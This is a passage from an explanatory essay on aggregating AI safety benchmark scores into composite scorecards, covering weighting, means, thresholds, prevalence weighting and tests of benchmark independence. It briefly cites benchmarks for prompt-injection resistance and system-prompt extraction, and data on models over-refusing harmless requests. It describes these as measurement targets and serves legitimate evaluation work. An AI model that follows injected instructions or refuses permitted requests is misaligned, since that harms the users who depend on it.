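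The scale also depends on how much credit a partial success earns. Jiang and colleagues report averages between 0.775 and 0.885, while the share of episodes passed runs from 59% to 74%. The averages are apparently higher because they include partial credit, since an episode can have up to three checks and its numerical score is the fraction passed. Partial credit is reasonable for many tasks, but an agent that sends the right document to the wrong person has failed to protect privacy, even though it completed part of the task.

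A scorecard also needs a rule for missing scores. Suppose Larch had never taken the deception test, on which it scored 38. Filling the gap with the average of its two competitors' scores, 71.5, would raise its composite from 79 to 87. The OECD handbook calls filling in missing data "both seductive and dangerous", and notes that no statistical test can establish whether a score is missing because of the value it would have had. Scores go missing for that reason when a developer skips a test because its model would fail. Leaving the composite blank is safer than filling in the missing score.

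### Weights as exchange rates

In a weighted arithmetic mean, the ratio between two weights is an exchange rate. If biological misuse has a weight of 0.4 and bias has 0.1, a one-point gain on biological misuse offsets a four-point loss on bias. A builder who can't explain why four to one is the right rate can't justify the weights. Equal weights need justification too, because they set every exchange rate at one to one.

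Asking experts is the obvious alternative, but it only moves the judgment to someone else. Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) discuss a statistical approach called data envelopment analysis, which can reduce both the dependence on rescaling and the need for subjective weights. In its simplest form, it gives each country the weights that give it the highest score. This has some appeal when countries have different priorities, since a government has little reason to object to weights chosen in its favour. It would be a terrible rule for safety, because it would put all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's weight on constraints and give the model 100%.

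### Effective weight

The weight written in the formula, or nominal weight, says how many points a component adds to the composite. It doesn't say how far the component explains why one model beats another. That is its effective weight:

effective weight of component i = wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

Here wᵢ is the nominal weight, xᵢ is the component score, and S is the composite, which is the weighted sum of the component scores. Var(S) is the variance of the composite, which measures how much it differs between models. Cov(xᵢ, S) is the covariance of the component score and the composite, which is large and positive when models that do well on the component also tend to do well overall. The effective weights add up to 1 because the weighted covariances add up to Var(S).

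With equal nominal weights of 20% on the five MemRiskBench risks, the effective weights are:

| | Stale | Conflict | Leakage | Revoked | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal weight | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effective weight | 9% | 29% | 48% | 27% | −14% |

(The second row adds up to 99% because of rounding.) Leakage accounts for nearly half of the differences between composite scores because leakage scores vary widely. The negative figure for constraints means that models with better totals tended to do worse on constraints, so this component narrows the gaps between models. Five models are far too few to treat these percentages as stable, but a publisher with fifty models could quickly calculate them and print them beside the nominal weights.

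A component loses effective weight when it saturates. For example, a scorecard for three invented models gives equal weight to blunt harmful requests and disguised attacks. The developers then train all three models to refuse blunt requests, and performance on disguised attacks stays the same.

| Model | Blunt requests, before | Blunt requests, after | Disguised attacks | Mean, before | Mean, after |
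|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 70 | 99 | 80 | 75 | 89.5 |
| Cedar | 50 | 98 | 60 | 55 | 79 |
| Elm | 90 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 85 |

Elm is best at refusing blunt requests both times, but it falls from first place to second overall. The effective weight of blunt requests drops from 71% to 5%, while their nominal weight stays at 50%, and the new overall ranking is the same as the ranking on disguised attacks.

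Real scorecards contain many components like this. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 57 safety datasets and found that about a third of the tasks had average scores above 0.9. Every model in the results table scored at least 0.95 on the easiest task, while scores on one of the hardest ranged from 0 to 1. An equally weighted average therefore ranks models mostly by their scores on the hard tasks, whether or not those tasks concern the worst harms.

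Rescaling the saturated benchmark would restore its influence, but a difference between 99 and 100, which may come from a single grading error, would then count as much as a difference between 60 and 80 on another benchmark. A better option is to remove the benchmark from the average and use it as a minimum requirement.

Economists have found that a component's stated importance often differs from its actual importance. Paruolo (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, used a related measure of each component's influence to examine five composite indicators, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The nominal weights hardly ever matched the measured influence. Changing the weights often couldn't fix the mismatch, because correlations between components made the intended balance impossible to achieve. Two benchmarks that measure nearly the same thing can also count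 one trait twice, which requires separate checks.

An equally weighted average can hide large differences between domains. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested commercial models in ten domains and reported a mean safety score of 73.2%. The domain averages ranged from 95.7% on misinformation to 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest overall score, 86.2%, but scored only 45.5% on privacy and impersonation. Command R had the lowest overall score, 52.4%, despite scoring 90.9% on misinformation.

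The published figures are enough to calculate upper limits on the effective weights. Each domain has a nominal weight of 10%, but scores on misinformation vary so little that the domain can't account for more than about 6.5% of the differences between overall scores, even if it correlates perfectly with them. For sexually explicit content, where scores ran from 8.7% to 100%, the limit is about 24%. A reader who thinks false medical information matters more than erotica might want misinformation to have the larger effective weight.

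The study comes from a vendor, Aymara, whose own software wrote the prompts and graded the answers. A human reviewer agreed with the software on 93% of a sample of 226, which supports the grading but not the choice of policies. For instance, one policy treats impersonating a public figure as a violation, but Contreras notes that developers may regard some of that as satire. After correcting for multiple comparisons, he found no significant difference between any two models, but this is weak evidence that they are equally safe. The test treated differences in scores between easy and hard domains as noise, even though every model faced the same domains. Comparing the models domain by domain would probably have shown significant differences between some of them.

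### From the arithmetic to the geometric mean

Weights set the exchange rate at which components compensate for one another, and the aggregation rule determines whether that rate stays the same when a score gets very low. In the arithmetic mean it does:

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The scores x run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1. A given drop in one component's score lowers the composite by the same amount at every level, even close to zero. Economists call such components perfect substitutes. In Li and colleagues' results, the top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, averaged 0.90 on safety while scoring 0.25 on resisting attempts to extract its hidden instructions.

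The United Nations' Human Development Index had the same property for its first twenty years. It averaged a country's scores for health, education and income, so enough income could make up for any amount of early death. Herrero, Martínez and Villar (2010), in *Improving the Measurement of Human Development*, proposed replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean, and the index made that change in 2010:

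G = x₁^(w₁) × x₂^(w₂) × … × xₙ^(wₙ)

With equal weights, a country that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three dimensions has the same arithmetic mean as a country that scores 0.7 on all three. Its geometric mean is lower, at 0.62 compared with 0.70. *New HDI 2010*, a set of questions and answers about the revised index, explains that under the new formula high achievement in one dimension no longer compensates linearly for low achievement in another.

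The same change would put Maple ahead of Larch, the leader on the arithmetic mean, by 76 to 74. It would also separate two improvements that each add one point to Larch's arithmetic mean. Raising its deception score from 38 to 42 would add about 1.9 points, while raising its share of harmless requests answered from 92 to 96 would add only about 0.8, so a developer trying to rank higher would have a reason to work on deception.

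Critics of the new index objected to the trade-offs this creates. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, argued that most users would probably not notice a large change in what the index implicitly valued. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* identifies the switch to the geometric mean as the revision that most affected these trade-offs. Under the geometric mean with equal weights, the value of a small gain in health relative to an equal gain in income is the income score divided by the health score. In a country with 0.8 on health and 0.2 on income, a point of health is therefore worth a quarter of a point of income, whereas under the old formula it was worth a full point. The new formula thus implies that long life matters less in poor countries, whether or not anyone at the United Nations believed this.

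A safety scorecard would have the same side effect. If a model scored very badly on bias and fairly well on biological misuse, a one-point gain on bias would raise the geometric mean more than a one-point gain on biological misuse, regardless of which the builder thought more important. The builder can reduce this effect by adjusting the nominal weights but can't remove it, because the rule is meant to reward improvement where scores are lowest.

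NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa* defended the revision by arguing that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like the resulting ranking. This is good advice for scorecard builders too, and the easiest way to follow it is to fix and publish the rule before looking at any model's composite.

### Rules that allow less compensation

The harmonic mean goes further than the geometric mean in limiting compensation:

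H = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂ + … + wₙ/xₙ)

The minimum allows none at all:

M = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

All four belong to the family of generalized means, or power means, which raise the scores to some power, average them and undo the power. Lowering the power reduces compensation, from the arithmetic mean (power 1) through the geometric (the limit at 0) and the harmonic (−1) towards the minimum. *Inequality Adjustment Criteria for the Human Development Index* (2010) describes generalized means as a way to penalize uneven results across dimensions. A scorecard's builder can therefore choose how much compensation to allow, but still has to justify that choice.

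*Libra-Leaderboard* combines safety with capability and uses a different approach. It measures how far a model is from a perfect score on both:

D = 1 − √( ((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2 )

Here x is the safety score and y the capability score. Squaring makes large shortfalls count disproportionately. A model with 0.5 on safety and 0.9 on capability gets 0.64, while one with 0.7 on both gets 0.70, although both have an arithmetic mean of 0.70. Li and colleagues also considered the root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), but rejected it because it does not promote balance. In fact, it rewards imbalance, giving the uneven model 0.73 and the balanced one 0.70.

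The table applies the rules to MemRiskBench, with equal weights and the distance formula extended to five scores. The last column shows how much compensation each rule allows by giving the composite of an imaginary model that passes 1 of 24 leakage episodes, as Qwen2.5-1.5B does, and scores perfectly on everything else.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3.5-mini | 4% on leakage, perfect elsewhere |
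|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 59.2 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 74.2 | 81 |
| Distance to optimum | 48.7 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 66.8 | 69.1 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 40.4 | 59.7 | 55.8 | 69.4 | 71.7 | 53 |
| Harmonic mean | 16.8 | 53.0 | 38.6 | 65.6 | 68.7 | 18 |
| Minimum | 4.2 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 4 |

The gap between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B looks modest on the arithmetic mean (59% against 65%), but it is wider on the geometric mean (40% against 60%) and the minimum (4% against 25%). Qwen2.5-3B leads Llama 3.2-3B on the arithmetic mean because it did better with stale facts and revoked memories, but Llama 3.2-3B leads on every other rule in the table because it passed twice as many leakage episodes.

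### How these rules fail

The geometric mean is very sensitive to component scores near zero. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed one of 24 leakage episodes, and its geometric mean was 40%. Failing that episode would have lowered the mean to zero, and passing one more would have raised it to 46%. Either change would have moved the arithmetic mean by less than one point. The harmonic mean is even more sensitive, and it is undefined when a component scores zero unless the builder sets it to zero by convention. A builder who uses the geometric or harmonic mean needs long tests for the components where models do worst, so that one lucky answer is less likely to make a large difference to the score.

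Neither of them works well with min–max scaling, which always gives the lowest-scoring model on each component a zero. Among the four larger models, Phi-3.5-mini would get a geometric mean of zero because it passed 21 constraint episodes and the others passed 22. The Human Development Index instead uses fixed bounds to put its components on a common scale.

The minimum depends only on the worst score, so a developer gets no credit for improving any other. The worst score also tends to come from the hardest test, which may have little to do with the most serious risk. All five MemRiskBench models did worst on leakage, so the minimum ranks them by leakage alone. If Jiang and colleagues had written easier leakage episodes, another risk might have decided the order. Adding components also makes it more likely that at least one score is low by chance. If a model's long-run pass rate is 75% on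 each of five risks, its expected minimum is around 65% when each test has only 24 episodes.

The distance to the optimum avoids these extremes, but it still lets a high score on one measure make up for much of a low score on the other. A model with perfect capability and a safety score of 0.5 gets 0.65, slightly more than a model with 0.64 on both. Combining safety with capability is a strange choice for measuring safety, since a developer can climb the leaderboard by making a model better at mathematics. Li and colleagues combined them deliberately, to reward developers for improving both, and they also publish the safety scores.

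The mean win rate avoids scales altogether. For each component, it asks what share of the other models a given model beats, with a tie counting as half a win, and then averages these shares:

W = (1/n) × the sum over components of (models beaten + ½ × models tied) / (number of models − 1)

Win rates don't reflect the size of a win, so a narrow win on one component makes up for a disastrous loss to the same competitor on another. Qwen2.5-3B gets 57.5% despite scoring 3 out of 24 on leakage, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gets 25% and Llama 3.2-3B gets 32.5%. The OECD handbook says that ranking in general resists outliers but loses information about levels. The win rates could therefore stay the same even if every model became twice as dangerous.

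The result also depends on which other models are in the table. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini tie at 67.5%. Removing Llama 3.2-3B puts Phi ahead by 63% to 60%, while removing Qwen2.5-3B instead puts Qwen2.5-7B ahead by 73% to 70%. Neither model's behaviour has changed, so a buyer's choice between the two should not depend on whether a third was tested.

Finally, the builder can set a threshold tᵢ for each component and require a model to pass every one:

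pass if x₁ ≥ t₁ and x₂ ≥ t₂ and … and xₙ ≥ tₙ; otherwise fail

Under a threshold rule, a model that scores below the threshold on any risk fails, however well it does on the others. With a threshold of 50% on each risk, all five models fail on leakage, which seems a more useful finding than any of the rankings. The rule doesn't distinguish between models that pass every threshold, so it gives a developer no reason to improve a component that already passes.

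Thresholds also let a small difference in score turn a pass into a fail. Suppose the threshold is 70% and a model would pass 75% of episodes on each of five risks in the long run. With 24 episodes per risk, it needs 17 passes to clear a risk, which happens about 77% of the time. If the results are independent, it will clear all five only about 26% of the time. With 240 episodes per risk, that rises to about 84%. A publisher who adopts thresholds without adding episodes will fail many models that deserve to pass, and will pass some that don't. How to set the thresholds for a release or a purchase is a separate decision.

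For ranking, I would start with the geometric mean on fixed scales and check whether the order stays the same under the arithmetic mean. If it changes, as it does for Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the models have different weaknesses and the data don't justify ranking either above the other. Thresholds suit the few components where a high score elsewhere shouldn't make up for a low one.

### How often and how bad

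None of these rules takes account of how common or how serious each kind of failure is. Yu and colleagues bring in frequency with a simple formula:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

One analysis combined refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark with prevalence data from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Sonnet refused similar shares of requests for sexual content (83%) and requests involving violence or extremism (85%). But sexual content appeared in about 5.9% of WildChat queries, and violence or extremism in about 0.8%. The estimated frequencies are therefore 103 failures per 10,000 queries for sexual content and 12 for violence or extremism, so the first is nearly nine times the second.

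The tenfold gap is between kinds of harm, not between models with similar scores on the same kind, because prevalence multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. For this reason, Yu and colleagues say their adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within each category, but the ranking can change when a builder adds the categories together. Across the four categories they examined, Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of requests on average and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refused 83%. Weighted by prevalence, Opus does worse, with about 200 failures per 10,000 queries against 137 for Llama 3, because it refused fewer requests for sexual content. Both models date from 2024, but the same reversal could happen with other pairs.

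Prevalence weights therefore need as much scrutiny as any others. In this example they give sexual content 86% of the weight and self-harm less than 1%. Few people would accept that as a summary of safety, and Yu and colleagues don't propose it as one. WildChat's users are also not a representative sample, and a company that sells tutoring to schools will see different requests.

To account for severity as well, they multiply three terms:

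expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × harm per failure

One worked example concerns copyright liability on a platform with a thousand daily users, each making about ten queries a day. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced copyrighted material in roughly 1% of jailbreak attempts, and about 1% of real conversations contained a known jailbreak pattern. An estimated one in a thousand alleged infringements leads to a lawsuit. With some 3 million queries a year and a typical award of about $32,000, the expected liability is on the order of $10,000 a year.

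This calculation is useful because a reader can dispute each number separately. Awards within two standard deviations of the average, on a logarithmic scale, run from $345 to $2.9 million, so the answer could plausibly be a hundred times smaller or larger. The estimate measures what the platform might have to pay rather than the harm done. A novelist whose book the model copies loses something even if she never sues, but the enforcement term removes nearly all such cases from the estimate.

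Copyright is a convenient example because courts award damages for infringement. Yu and colleagues could draw on 202 awards, but no comparable record exists for help with a biological weapon. Serious attempts are very rare, their prevalence is mostly unknown, and one success could do more harm than everything else on the scorecard combined. Multiplying a guess at prevalence by a guess at harm would produce a severity weight that nobody could defend to within a factor of a thousand. A separate threshold for that component at least keeps these guesses from determining how much other components, such as politeness, count toward the score.

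## Checking whether the benchmarks are independent

If two benchmarks in a scorecard of five equally weighted components measure nearly the same thing, the scorecard contains fewer than five separate pieces of evidence. No rule for combining the scores will reveal this overlap, so the builder has to compare the benchmarks with one another. To do that, she first has to decide what she means by "independent".

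### Four senses of independence

Two benchmarks have independent content if they test different things, as Larch's biological-misuse and privacy benchmarks do. They have independent scores if a model's result on one doesn't help predict its result on the other. They have independent causes if separate mechanisms inside a model produce the two results, so that changing one mechanism doesn't affect the other result. They have independent failures if, in real use, one kind of failure doesn't make the other more likely in the same episode.

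Independence in one of these senses doesn't guarantee independence in another. Larch's biological-misuse and privacy tests share no topics, but if developers train models to refuse suspicious requests in general, models will rank much the same on both. Failures can also occur together even when benchmark scores are uncorrelated. Across fifty models, obeying hidden instructions could be unrelated to carelessness with private data, yet a single malicious email could cause both failures in one office assistant.

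| Sense of independence | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Different content | Read or cluster the prompts | Whether models respond differently to the different topics |
| Uncorrelated scores | Correlation, factor analysis or item response theory, across many models | Why the scores move together |
| Separate causes | Alter a mechanism inside a model and rerun both benchmarks | Whether other models work the same way |
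| Failures that don't coincide | Test both risks in the same task | How often the same conditions arise elsewhere |

### Comparing the prompts

Builders who have thousands of prompts to compare can use software for a first pass. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared five open collections, including prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate. They used an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then compressed the lists to two dimensions and grouped neighbouring prompts.

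The final analysis had six clusters, with themes such as self-harm, illegal weapons and privacy. Their silhouette score was 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 1, where high values mean compact, well-separated groups, so the clusters are recognizable but overlap. The GretelAI collection concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. Anyone building a scorecard from only one of these would leave a gap in coverage, which a map of the clusters makes easy to see.

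The map may partly reflect writing style. Prompts in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, the two collections that stood out by topic, have median lengths above 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three. More importantly, Bennion and colleagues compared prompts, not models' answers, so their results can't show whether a model that fails on privacy also tends to fail on self-harm.

### From correlations to factors

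To find out, the builder needs scores from many models. The usual measure of how far two sets of scores rise and fall together is the correlation coefficient:

r = Cov(x, y) / (SD(x) × SD(y))

Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives a correlation between −1 and 1. A value near 1 means models that score high on one benchmark also score high on the other, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and −1 means one score falls steadily as the other rises. Many studies use Spearman's version, which first replaces the scores with ranks, so uneven scales matter less.

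Eight benchmarks have 28 pairwise correlations, which are hard to take in at once. Factor analysis is a way to find out whether a few latent factors, or unobserved traits, could account for all of them. It works like this:

1. Collect every model's score on every benchmark and calculate the correlation for each pair of benchmarks.
2. Treat each standardized score as a weighted sum of unobserved factors, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark: xᵢ = λᵢ₁F₁ + λᵢ₂F₂ + … + eᵢ. The weights λ are called loadings.
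3. Find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. With a single factor, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 imply a correlation of 0.72.
4. Repeat with more factors and decide where to stop. One common method, parallel analysis, keeps only factors stronger than those that turn up by chance in random data of the same size.
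5. Look at which benchmarks load heavily on each factor and give it a name.

The last step is a matter of judgment, because two researchers could agree on every number and still disagree about whether to call a factor "honesty".

### Item response theory

Factor analysis needs one score per model on each benchmark, and a plain pass rate is a crude choice because it counts every prompt equally. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how difficult and how informative each prompt is. Its two-parameter version gives the probability that a model passes a prompt:

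P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models with ability just below b from those just above. "Ability" means only the tendency to give the answer the benchmark rewards. On a benchmark of harmful requests, that is usually a refusal.

If a prompt has a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance of passing. If the prompt's discrimination is 2, a model with an ability of 2 passes 88% of the time and one with an ability of 0 passes 12% of the time. If the discrimination is only 0.5, those figures are 62% and 38%, so one answer is much weaker evidence of the model's ability. Software estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together by searching for the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

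The formula also shows why saturated benchmarks provide little information. The information a prompt provides about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. A prompt that the model passes 98% of the time provides only 8% as much information as an equally discriminating one that it passes half the time.

### Three factors in eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, combined the two methods in what they believe is the largest analysis of its kind. They tested 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks containing 5,255 prompts in total. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests. Of the other three, OR-Bench-Hard tests over-refusal, TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, and Health-ORSC is a set of health questions.

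The team dropped prompts on which all the models got the same mark, then fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately to get an ability score for each model on each benchmark. The factor analysis included only the 134 models with a valid mark on every remaining prompt. One factor explained 47% of the variance in these scores, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were marked |
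|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | LLM judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Text-similarity measure; classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate at 0.89, and both correlate with OR-Bench-Hard at between −0.67 and −0.77. Since a high score on OR-Bench-Hard means answering harmless requests, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. The truthfulness factor is nearly unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01. Contextual harm is less distinct from refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.65.

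The evidence for the third factor is weaker than for the other two. One version of parallel analysis keeps three factors, but a variant using principal components keeps two. When the team fitted a multidimensional IRT model to the individual prompts, a criterion that penalizes complexity also selected two. Predictions for models left out of the fitting improved a lot with a second dimension, less with a third and only slightly with a fourth. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that there are at least two dimensions and use three to describe the rest of the structure.

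The marking method gives another reason for doubt. The team marked only AdvBench and Health-ORSC by string matching, in which software looks for set phrases in the answer. Models that phrase their answers conventionally might do well on both for that reason alone. An LLM judge marked all four refusal-strictness benchmarks but neither truthfulness benchmark. The study can't separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the marking, but the team could test this with little extra work by re-marking the stored answers with a common judge.

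"Truthfulness" is also an odd name for a factor that includes Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the factor names summarize patterns in the loadings and do not necessarily refer to validated constructs.

Their analysis has a practical use even if the names are wrong. Choosing about ten prompts one at a time, based on the model's earlier answers, gave estimates of its score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than using ten random prompts. This cost 1–3% as much as running the full test. A publisher could spend the savings on testing for risks that its scorecard doesn't yet cover.

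### What correlation does to an average

Suppose a scorecard gives equal weight to HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Averaging two independent, equally spread scores halves the variance between models, but averaging two scores with a correlation of r only multiplies it by (1 + r)/2. For k scores that all have this correlation with one another, the number of independent scores that would have the same effect is:

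effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For two benchmarks correlated at 0.89, this is 2/1.89, or about 1.06, so together they provide little more information than one benchmark alone.

Such repetition also changes the balance of the scorecard. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which examined 12 benchmarks for AI systems that deal with the physical world, warns that aggregation can give disproportionate weight to whatever the benchmarks measure repeatedly. If a builder averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and an unrelated test of truthfulness, truthfulness has a nominal weight of 33% but an effective weight of 21%. She can correct most of this imbalance by averaging the two refusal benchmarks first and counting the pair as one benchmark.

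She doesn't have to drop either benchmark. A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variance on each one unexplained by the other, and a model that does well on one and badly on the other deserves a closer look. Two similar tests also measure the shared trait more reliably than one.

Negative correlation causes the opposite problem. Averaging two equally spread scores multiplies the spread between models, measured by the standard deviation, by √((1 + r)/2). At a correlation of −0.7, this is 0.39, so the averages are only 39% as spread out as the scores that went into them. For example:

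| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 50 | 70 | +40 |
| Lax | 50 | 90 | 70 | −40 |
| Discerning | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

The strict and lax models have the same average, although a school and a security researcher would want very different things from a model. Random error also matters more when models' scores are close together. If each component score has a standard deviation of 20 points between models and a random error of 3 points, the error is 15% of the standard deviation for each component but 27% for their average.

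Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that reversing OR-Bench-Hard before averaging makes the composite more coherent. With HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and the reversed score, the ranking from 25 well-chosen prompts had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, up from 0.79. But the reversed composite measures strictness and gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so it would be a bad basis for a safety ranking even if it is precise.

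The unreversed average is useful despite its small spread. It cancels most of the differences in strictness between models and leaves the differences in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which puts the discerning model ahead. A publisher can report the average as a measure of discernment and the difference between the two scores as a measure of strictness.

### Where safety tests disagree

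The pattern in refusals doesn't extend to safety in general. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if recorded agent actions are unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers 18 models on the other three benchmarks.

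AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.02 with R-Judge and −0.33 with InjecAgent, while R-Judge and InjecAgent had a correlation of 0.30. The median correlation was 0.22 in an analysis that also included two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. Parallel analysis on the ranks kept no factors, and removing Meta's models reversed the direction of AgentHarm's relationship to the strongest component. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) had earlier compared 12 models and also found that four agent-safety benchmarks ranked them differently.

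The two halves of each of the three benchmarks ranked the models very similarly, so a shortage of prompts can't explain the disagreement between benchmarks. Differences in scoring explain some of it. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well through incompetence. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models but labeled only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless.

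Wang and colleagues didn't expect benchmarks of such different behaviours to agree, and don't treat the disagreement as a fault in any of them. They did find agreement where two tests measured the same behaviour. After they adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that the team combined with common jailbreaks. The tendency to comply with harmful requests seems to carry over from chat to tool use, but no one has shown the same for "safety" as a whole.

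Benchmarks with the same stated purpose don't always agree, though. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them safety benchmarks, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure. After excluding eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they found that capability benchmarks for the same concept agreed fairly consistently, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks for the same concept were close to zero or negative.

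One reason is that the labels are broad. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of 210 safety benchmarks (38%) explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, regulation or social standard, so two teams can both test "bias" and mean different things by it. Another reason is the scoring format. Desai and colleagues used shared concept and shared scoring format together to predict how similarly two benchmarks rank models, and found that format was about twice as strong a predictor. Whether both benchmarks used an LLM judge was a stronger predictor still, and after the team accounted for it, shared concept no longer predicted greater similarity.

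If every component of a scorecard uses the same model as judge, that model's quirks can make the components look more alike than they are. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied the model under test, the model that questioned it and the model that judged the answers. The choice of judge accounted for about a quarter of the variance left after removing the effects of the other two. A builder should score a sample of answers with a second judge and recalculate the correlations.

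Even a single benchmark can combine several traits. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models' answers to 398 HarmBench prompts from the HELM Safety leaderboard. They counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. The average pass rate was 67%, so HarmBench wasn't saturated at that standard. A statistical model with three abilities, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer text and requests to reproduce copyrighted material, predicted held-out answers better than any with one ability, reducing the prediction error from 0.32 to 0.26.

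This is more consistent with the correlation of 0.89 than it might seem. About 100 of HarmBench's 400 prompts concern copyright, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose version has 296 prompts, appear to have left them out. Refusing to help with a poison and refusing to print song lyrics may well be separate tendencies.

### Too few models and too many relatives

Wang and colleagues began with seven models and found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm. Models that were better at recognizing harmless behaviour seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When groups of seven were drawn at random from those 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

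A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval shows how little such samples can establish:

| Correlation | Models | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.64 | 7 | −0.94 to 0.22 |
| 0.22 | 18 | −0.28 to 0.62 |
| 0.89 | 134 | 0.85 to 0.92 |

The seven-model result was therefore compatible with no relationship. A correlation of 0.22 across 18 models is compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong one. Finding no factors in a parallel analysis of so small a sample is weak evidence that none exist.

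These intervals are still too narrow, because they treat every model as a separate observation. Models from one developer often share training data and safety methods, and some are built from the same earlier model. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family and 19 from Mistral. If the 134 in the factor analysis provided only as much evidence as 30 unrelated models, the interval around 0.89 would widen to roughly 0.78 to 0.95. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would still overlap heavily, but the data might be too weak to support finer distinctions, such as whether there are two factors or three.

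Desai and colleagues resampled whole model families so that a large family wouldn't count as many independent data points. They drew families at random, with replacement, recalculated the correlations, and repeated this many times. Wang and colleagues instead removed one developer at a time, and the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer they removed. A publisher that has the scores can run either check in minutes.

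Saturation can also produce a low correlation, because the small differences that remain between models are mostly noise. A builder should therefore check how much scores vary before concluding that two benchmarks measure different things.

### Safety scores that track capability

A safety benchmark can also overlap with something that isn't on the scorecard. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether common safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. If they do, a developer can raise its safety scores by training a bigger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the team called safetywashing.

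*Safetywashing* took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varied most across the models. This component captured about 71% of the variance and served as each model's capability score. The paper then calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, both of which measure how well answers match human preferences. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so by this measure MT-Bench looked like another capability test.

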